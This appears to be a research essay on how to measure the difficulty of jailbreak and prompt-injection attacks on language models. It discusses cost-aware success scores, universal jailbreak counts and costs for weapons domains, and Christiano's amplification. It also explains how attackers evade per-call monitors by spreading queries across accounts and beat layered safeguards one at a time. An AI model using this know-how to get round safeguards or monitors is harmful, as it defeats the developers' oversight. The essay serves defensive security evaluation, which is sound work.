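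Gleave has worked on attacks of this kind for a decade and doubted for most of that time that the problem had a solution. The results led him to think that defenders now have the advantage in one area, keeping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long conversation. To get such help, an attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing. Gleave is less hopeful about requests that also have legitimate uses, such as finding flaws in software.

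### Success rates that hide the effort

Most published tests don't measure search cost. They give each attack a fixed budget and report its success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it worked. If the budget allows 200 messages, an attack that succeeds on its first message gets the same score as one that needs all 200.

Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. One of the tracker's tests covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model has to process. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

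By these rates, the Nvidia model is about 41 times as vulnerable. If every attack on a given model had the same independent chance of working, the attacker would need about 650 tries on average against Gemini and fewer than six against Nemotron, a ratio of more than 110. But Gemini's 2.3% could also mean that 2.3% of the test cases fail almost every time and the others never do. In that case, more tries would not help the attacker, who would do better to look for cases like the ones that fail. The rate at 15 attacks fits both possibilities because it is a single point on the curve of success against effort. The tracker did find that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained attack, so a rate measured with few attacks will understate the risk there.

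Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, proposed a score in October that takes effort into account. An attack gets 1 for a request on which it succeeds and 0 for a failure, and each success then loses something for every extra call to the model under attack:

score = max(0, S − c(K/N)²)

S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, K is the number of calls after the first, N is the most extra calls the budget allows, and c sets the size of the penalty. The attack's overall score is the average over all requests. With c at 0.2, the value Menon and Cheng use, a success on the first call scores 1, one that takes half the extra calls scores 0.95, and one that takes all of them scores 0.8.

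Three attacks were tested on three small open models, with 100 harmful requests for each. One attack optimizes its prompt over up to 250 steps, another revises its prompt up to 20 times, and the third makes a single attempt. Penalizing success rates for attack cost lowered the optimizing attack's score by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points. On Zephyr, one of the models, the attack that revises its prompt had a 60% success rate before the penalty, almost the same as the single attempt's 60.8%. The penalty lowered its score to 48% and left the single attempt's unchanged.

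The score reflects a difference that the plain rate hides, but compresses it a great deal. Suppose one attack succeeds on every request at the first call and another at the 250th. Their scores are 100% and 80%, although the second takes 250 times as many calls. A developer comparing search costs would learn more from the number of calls. The scores for the attack that revises its prompt are even less informative, because each is exactly 0.8 times the plain rate. Menon and Cheng therefore counted every success of this attack as though it had used the whole budget, so its scores can't distinguish quick successes from slow ones.

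Menon and Cheng counted calls to the model instead of computing power, which Ehghaghi and colleagues used, because every call gives the developer a chance to notice the attack. The risk of being noticed can matter more to an attacker than the cost of the queries. If a monitor has a 1% chance of catching her on each call, she has an 82% chance of making 20 calls unnoticed, but only an 8% chance of making 250. Menon and Cheng haven't tested how well real monitors detect such attacks, and their penalty doesn't depend on the detection rate. An attacker who spreads her calls over many accounts would be harder to catch than this calculation assumes.

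## Why "more secure" can mean several things

Testers have measured the difficulty of attacks in contractors' minutes, experts' hours, model calls, arithmetic operations and dollars. One policy may take more hours to break than another but fewer dollars, so "more secure" is ambiguous until someone chooses a measure. Christiano noticed this ambiguity in 2016 and asked only that difficulty increase by some measure. Whether that is enough depends on how the measures are related.

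### Eight ways to make an attack harder

An attack can be hard in at least eight ways, and a defender can often make it harder in one way while leaving the others almost unchanged.

| Kind of difficulty | A change that raises it |
|---|---|
| Time | Accepting fewer messages per second |
| Queries | Giving replies that reveal less, so that the attacker learns less from each one |
| Money | Requiring a deposit for every new account |
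| Skill | Blocking all published jailbreaks, so that attackers have to invent their own |
| Access | Keeping the weights on the developer's own servers |
| Inside knowledge | Replacing a secret key when an employee who knows it leaves |
| Reliability | Adding randomness, so that an input that worked once often fails the next time |
| Risk of being caught | Checking customers' identities and reviewing suspicious conversations |

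Attackers can trade some of these resources for others. They can use money to buy more queries, hire an expert or bribe an insider, and they can save time by using more machines. How much of one resource it takes to replace another varies between attackers. A talented student with no money finds a deposit harder to overcome than a puzzle, while a criminal gang may find the puzzle harder.

Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks separates skill at hacking from skill at prompting language models, because a jailbreak can require a lot of one and little of the other. Reliability is a standard that the attacker sets for the result, whereas the other seven are resources the attacker uses. An attacker with a higher standard needs more time, queries and money.

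### When one policy dominates another

One policy is clearly more secure than another if it is at least as hard for everyone to attack. To make this exact, let t be a list of limits on what an attacker may spend (so many hours, so many queries, so many dollars) and let a be the kind of access she has. Write s_π(t, a) for the highest probability with which any attacker with access a who stays within t can make the policy π fail. A policy π′ dominates π if

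s_π′(t, a) ≤ s_π(t, a) for every t and a under consideration.

Both sides have to use the same test for what counts as bad. The measured effort also has to include the work of finding the input. Otherwise, an attacker with a failing input hard-coded succeeds against every policy that has one, and all such policies look equally weak.

Dominance is a demanding condition. If a coin toss decided which of two policies did better on each of eight measures, the chance that one policy would win all eight, and so dominate the other, would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or one in 128. Dominance should be more common than that in practice, because a developer who works hard on security usually improves several measures at once.

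If refusals don't count as bad behaviour, developers can guarantee that a changed policy won't fail on any input the original handled well by adding a filter that only replaces some replies with refusals. The attacker also learns very little from the filtered policy that she couldn't learn from the original, because the only new outputs she sees are refusals. Retraining a policy gives no such guarantee, because it can change the reply to any input.

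Two hypothetical chatbots, Lottery and Lock, show how dominance can fail. Each message to Lottery has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply. Lock never gives a harmful reply before an attacker's 3,000th message, but by then she has learned how its safeguards work and gets one every time from then on.

| Messages the attacker can send | Chance that Lottery fails | Chance that Lock fails |
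|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |

Breaking Lottery takes 10,000 messages on average and breaking Lock takes 3,000, so a developer who compared averages would choose Lottery. But if a million people send ten messages each, Lottery gives about 1,000 harmful replies and Lock gives none. An attacker who wants 50 harmful replies needs about 500,000 messages with Lottery and 3,049 with Lock. If the developer can limit each person to 2,000 messages, Lock gives no harmful replies, while Lottery still gives at least one to 18% of the people who send all 2,000.

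Measured costs also compare differently depending on how the attacker searches. Timm and colleagues estimated what two kinds of attacker would pay for a universal jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who drops unpromising prompts early would pay about the same for chemical weapons ($307) as for explosives ($316). One who tests every prompt in full would pay $3,300 for chemical weapons and $1,900 for explosives. Gemini is therefore about equally secure on both topics against the first attacker, but much more secure on chemical weapons against the second.

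### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

Rankings can also conflict when a developer replaces one model with the next. In early July 2026, FAR.AI's expert-made prompts included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3. Two weeks later, none of them worked universally on its successor, Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains (chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), Timm and colleagues found about as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. Random search also found more on Grok 4.5 overall.

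Which model is more secure depends on the badness test. A health ministry that worries mainly about engineered diseases could reasonably prefer Grok 4.5. But if the test covers all five domains and the attacker will accept a failure in any of them, the improvement in biology makes no difference to her, because finding a failure in chemical weapons or hacking costs her no more than before.

One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers allowed Grok 4.5 replies of up to 30,000 tokens but Grok 4.3 only 8,192. Longer replies have more room for harmful detail, which could make Grok 4.5 look worse. The effect is probably small, since fewer than 0.1% of the replies under the lower limit showed signs of being cut off.

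A larger problem is that the count of universal jailbreaks depends on the 75% cut-off. If all ten biology prompts had worked on 78% of requests to Grok 4.3 and 72% of requests to Grok 4.5, the count would have dropped from ten to zero, even though an attacker would hardly notice the difference.

### Is "some notion of difficulty" enough?

The requirement that amplification raise only "some notion of difficulty" is very weak if read literally, and much weaker than Christiano's requirement that capability increase in every direction.

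Suppose a developer makes a chatbot refuse every message written in Welsh. An attacker who knows only Welsh used to need an hour to break it and now never can. If we measure difficulty by the time such an attacker needs, it has gone from an hour to infinity. Everyone else can break the chatbot exactly as before. If refusals don't count as failures, the new chatbot even dominates the old one. So dominance doesn't guarantee a significant improvement either, because almost everyone may find the new policy just as easy to attack.

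The literal standard also allows rounds of amplification to cancel out. Suppose a chatbot takes an hour to break in Welsh and an hour in French. Each odd-numbered round doubles the time in Welsh and halves it in French, and each even-numbered round does the reverse. Every round doubles some notion of difficulty, but after thirty rounds the chatbot still takes an hour to break in either language.

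Christiano probably meant something more sensible. Amplification has to preserve every capability, because if a system loses its ability to use French, the next model inherits that loss. But a defender only needs attackers to fail, and a single notion of difficulty would be enough to show this if a high value meant that no attacker of concern could succeed.

This suggests that the developer has to choose one measure of security before the first round and keep it, which rules out alternating between Welsh and French. The measure also has to track the easiest attack available to the attackers who matter, which rules out the time a Welsh speaker needs to find a failure. Small losses of security against other attackers might be tolerable, but they compound. If each round cuts another attacker's work by 10%, only about 4% of it remains after thirty rounds, compared with 74% if each round cuts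 it by 1%.

Christiano's post contains a stricter test than the one in his definition. He says the goal is either to become convinced that amplification works or to find an obstruction, which he defines as a type of vulnerability that doesn't become significantly harder to exploit after a round of amplification. Under this test, every type has to get harder to exploit. Refusing Welsh would fail, because vulnerabilities in every other language would be as easy to exploit as before. The stricter test is the better definition, although a developer can only apply it to types of vulnerability that somebody has thought of.

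In his later essay, he settled on one measure of security, the complexity of the simplest query that works as an attack. It stays the same from round to round, but it doesn't track how much effort the easiest attack takes, because a rare query can be easy to find for someone who knows where to look.

### Reducing difficulty to one number

Buyers and regulators often want to rank products by security, which requires a single figure for each product. Security specialists have several ways to produce that figure, and each loses some information.

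Laboratories that certify products such as smart cards under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating computer security, score each attack on the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to the product that it requires. The sum of these scores determines how capable an attacker has to be to carry out the attack. Anthropic's jailbreak scale also adds up scores, but it mixes the attacker's effort with the harm.

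A total score hides which kind of difficulty produced it. Suppose a scheme gives six points to an attack that needs an expert and six to one that takes six weeks. An attack that takes an expert an afternoon then scores the same as one that takes an amateur six weeks. A company targeted by a foreign intelligence service should worry more about the expert's attack, while one targeted by bored teenagers should worry more about the amateur's. Adding the points assumes a fixed trade-off between time and skill, chosen by a committee, that doesn't match the trade-off any particular attacker faces.

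A market could also put a price on a system's security. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), Schechter argued that software companies neglect security because nobody can measure it in a way that buyers understand, so it wins them no customers. He proposed measuring it by the cost of breaking into a system, and wanted companies to keep doing so from the start of testing until they retire the product. According to Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006), Schechter coined the phrase "market price of vulnerability" for a measure of this kind in his thesis. A company could find the price by offering a reward for a flaw and raising it until somebody sells one.

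The price has an advantage over points because people who sell flaws have already weighed their time, skill and risk. But it also reflects factors unrelated to the product's security. A seller may demand more from a criminal buyer, or accept less because she wants the credit or prefers to stay within the law. If nobody sells a flaw, the product may be secure, or few capable people may have heard of the offer.

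Flaws are also easy to copy, so the same one can be sold many times. Financial Cryptography reports that an exploit for a serious Windows flaw sold for $4,000 around the end of 2005. If the sellers found 50 buyers at that price, they collected $200,000, so the price is very weak evidence of what the search cost. For a buyer, though, $4,000 is the cost of the attack. The market price measures the cost of getting a flaw, which can differ from the cost of finding it.

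An average cost in dollars, such as the one FAR.AI calculates, doesn't depend on the seller's motives, because it adds up what the search itself costs. It leaves out anything the attacker needs but can't buy, and it doesn't show how the chance of success changes with spending. At one cent a message, breaking Lottery costs $100 on average and breaking Lock costs $30, but neither figure shows that Lock is perfectly safe for the first 2,999 messages.

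Finally, a defender can describe one attacker in detail, such as a graduate student with public tools, $1,000 and a month to spare, and work out how hard it would be for her to make each policy fail. This ranks all policies in a single order with a clear meaning, which a points total lacks. The ranking holds only for that attacker, since Lock is the safer policy if the student can send 2,999 messages but the weaker one if she can send 3,000.

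If Dai is right that AI systems built with the same resources could have different abilities, Christiano's limit on how smart the attacker may be covers many attackers rather than one, and they might rank the same policies differently. A developer who publishes the costs of finding failures for several attackers, with their budgets and skills, gives up the single ranking but loses the least information.

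### How far rankings agree in practice

These conflicts would matter less if different attackers usually ranked policies in the same order, and FAR.AI's data offer some evidence that they do. Timm and colleagues tested the two models that their prompts could break, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in five domains. They ranked the ten combinations of model and domain by the average success rate of random prompts, then by that of the expert's prompts. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. Moving one item three places in a list of ten, while keeping the others in order, would give about the same correlation.

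An attacker with no skill and a highly skilled one found nearly the same things easy and hard. The ranking of models by dollar cost is also stable. Grok 4.5 was cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain with a price estimate for both, whether or not the attacker dropped unpromising prompts early.

The correlation is based on success rates rather than search costs, and on only two models. With ten combinations, a general difference between the two models could explain much of the agreement. The correlation doesn't include the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and their shared lower limit on cost doesn't show which is harder to break.

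The two attackers also combined the same 67 techniques, and neither learned from the model's replies, saw the weights or had to avoid getting caught. The correlation is good evidence that skill at combining known techniques doesn't change the ranking much. It isn't evidence that the ranking would hold for attackers who differ in access or inside knowledge, and those differences had the largest effect on the toy policy with the bad code.

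### Adding and multiplying

Even after a developer has chosen one notion of difficulty, the claim that a policy is "twice as hard" to attack can be mistaken. Christiano wants each round of amplification to multiply the attacker's work, and people often expect combining two safeguards to do the same.

Suppose two safeguards each let through one try in 1,000, independently. An attacker who has to get past both with the same try, and learns only whether she succeeded, needs a million tries on average, which is about 20 bits of security. If she can work on one safeguard at a time, she needs about 1,000 tries for each, or 2,000 in all, which is about 11 bits. If the safeguards share a weakness, so that whatever passes one also passes the other, the pair provides about 10 bits, the same as one safeguard alone.

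Small design details decide which of these applies. If a system gives the same refusal whichever safeguard stopped the message, the attacker needs closer to a million tries, but if it reveals which safeguard stopped the message, she can get past them one at a time. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of screening because one can catch what another misses. That is sound advice, but the number of layers doesn't show how much work they add for the attacker.

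Microsoft's LAN Manager, network software from 1987, protected passwords in a way that let attackers guess them in halves. It limited passwords to 14 characters, converted lowercase letters to capitals, split the result into two pieces of seven characters and hashed each piece separately. With 69 possible characters, a whole password has about 5.5 × 10²⁵ possibilities and a half has about 7.4 trillion. A good graphics card in 2020 could test 40 billion guesses a second, so trying every 14-character password would take about 44 million years if the system hashed them whole, but trying every possible half would take only about three minutes. Doubling the password's length from seven characters to 14 therefore added only one bit of security to the original 43 or so, when it should have raised the total to about 86.

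Hash functions are a subtler example because the attacker does have to beat both defences with the same input. A designer who wants a stronger hash function can run a message through two hash functions and join the outputs. A collision in the joined function is a pair of messages that collide in both. Many cryptographers expected the difficulty of finding one to be roughly the product of the difficulties for the two functions, and a version of the encryption program PGP joined two variants of SHA-1. Joux showed in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions* that the difficulty is roughly the sum.

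His attack uses the fact that functions such as SHA-1 read a message one block at a time and update a running value with each block. For a 160-bit function, finding two first blocks that lead to the same running value takes about 2⁸⁰ steps. Starting from that value, the attacker finds two second blocks that also lead to the same value. She can use either block in each position, so two collisions give her four messages with the same hash. After 80 collisions, she has 2⁸⁰ messages with the same hash, and two of them will probably collide in the other function as well.

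The attack takes about 81 × 2⁸⁰ steps, or 2⁸⁶, whereas multiplying the costs of attacking each function would give 2¹⁶⁰. It works even if the other function is ideal and has nothing in common with the first. Adding a third function raises the cost to the order of 2⁹⁵, compared with 2²⁴⁰ by multiplication.

The joined function is still at least as strong as each of its parts, since every collision in it is also a collision in both of them, but it is only a few bits stronger. Fischlin and Lehmann ask in *Security-Amplifying Combiners for Collision-Resistant Hash Functions* whether another way of combining two functions can do better than joining their outputs.

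Joux's attack works because once an attacker has beaten the first function, beating it again takes little extra work. She collects many messages that all collide under the first function, then searches them for a pair that also collides under the second. A universal jailbreak gives an attacker the same advantage against a chatbot. If one prompting technique gets any request past the first safeguard, she can reuse it in every attempt on the next, so the total work is the sum of the work needed to beat each safeguard, not the product.

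### Harder in time or in probability

Cryptographers have proved that joining hash functions can lower an attacker's chance of success, though it doesn't multiply the time an attack takes. *Amplifying Collision Resistance* (Canetti, Rivest and colleagues, 2007) considers a large family of hash functions, each with its own key, in which an attacker of a given size can find collisions for most keys but not all. The new function joins the outputs of q members of the family with independently chosen keys. A collision in the new function must work for every key at once, and the chance that none of the keys is hard shrinks exponentially as q grows.

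Suppose that attackers up to some size fail on at least half the keys. The proof requires joining 59 functions to bring the success rate down to one in a million, though 20 would be enough if joining functions multiplied the chances. The proof also covers only much smaller attackers, because it builds an attacker against a single function by running the attacker against the joined function many times, in this example about 20 million. If the original family withstands attackers of size 2⁸⁰, the theorem guarantees the joined function's security only against attackers of size up to about 2⁵⁶.

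This is compatible with Joux's result, since his attacker takes far more than 2⁵⁶ steps. In (t, ε)-security terms, joining functions lowers ε, the chance of success, but does not raise t, the budget it protects against. Canetti and colleagues admit that guarantees like theirs may be too weak to matter in practice. Christiano instead asked for a higher t, writing that attacking an amplified system should take "twice as long".

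The theorem also requires that some keys resist attacks that break others, and Canetti and colleagues point out that the starting values of functions like SHA-1 seem not to meet this requirement. Copies of one policy don't meet it either, because they share the same weaknesses. Having 59 copies vote on a reply would therefore barely change an attacker's chances.

Meta-execution, Christiano's proposed method of amplification, may add to the attacker's work rather than multiply it, for a similar reason. Once the attacker has a phrase that corrupts one copy, she still has to get the copies to write it to each other. Christiano hoped that overcoming the copies' caution would take "additional work", but by itself that is only added to the work of finding the phrase.

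If breaking the policy in one round takes time T, and getting the same flaw through the next round takes extra time S, then breaking the amplified policy takes T + S. That is at least twice T only if S is at least T, so for the total to double with each round, S would have to keep doubling too.

The randomness in meta-execution is a better candidate for multiplication, because it might make a carefully designed input produce the dangerous phrase only some of the time. If each of ten layers independently let the attack through half the time, the attack would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. As with the joined hash functions, this lowers the chance of success on each attempt. Christiano admits that a larger computation also gives the phrase more chances to turn up by accident, and he relies on reliability amplification to deal with those accidental failures.

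Christiano suggested an experiment that could help settle the matter. Researchers would pick a simple idea and test whether people working by meta-execution can make decisions without ever coming across it, even when someone designs the inputs to expose them to it. To learn whether each round of work adds a fixed amount to the attackers' time or multiplies it, they would also have to time the attackers over at least two rounds. If attacks take an hour at first, adding an hour and doubling the time both give two hours after one round. After the second round, adding gives three hours and doubling gives four, which are increases by factors of 1.5 and 2. Distinguishing these factors takes precise data. Redwood Research's interval for its hardened classifier, 1.5 to 3.5, includes both.

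### An argument that survives every round

Even real doubling could stop at some point, because Christiano's wrong but convincing argument might still persuade the judge at every level at which he examines his own reasoning. Christiano calls this a kind of fixed point, a mathematical term for something that a process leaves unchanged. A further round may expose a single mistaken step by breaking it into smaller ones, but it doesn't help if every step passes and the error lies in the judgment that such steps should convince anyone.

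Let F be the work needed to find such an argument. An attacker can use it against the policy from any round, so breaking a policy never takes more work than F, however many rounds the developer adds. Suppose the first policy takes an hour to break, each round doubles the time, and F is 10,000 hours, or about six months of work for ten people. The fourteenth round then reaches the limit, and later rounds don't make the policy any harder to break.

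Christiano doubts that a plainly wrong argument could survive so much scrutiny. If he is right, F may be infinite for arguments that deserve to count as failures. But any input that defeats the policy from every round sets a limit, even if it isn't an argument. One example is a phrase so common that the copies can't avoid writing it.

Like every other cost, F depends on the attacker. People might never find a fixed point that a far more intelligent system could construct quickly, and Christiano wanted protection against attackers smarter than the policy's builders.
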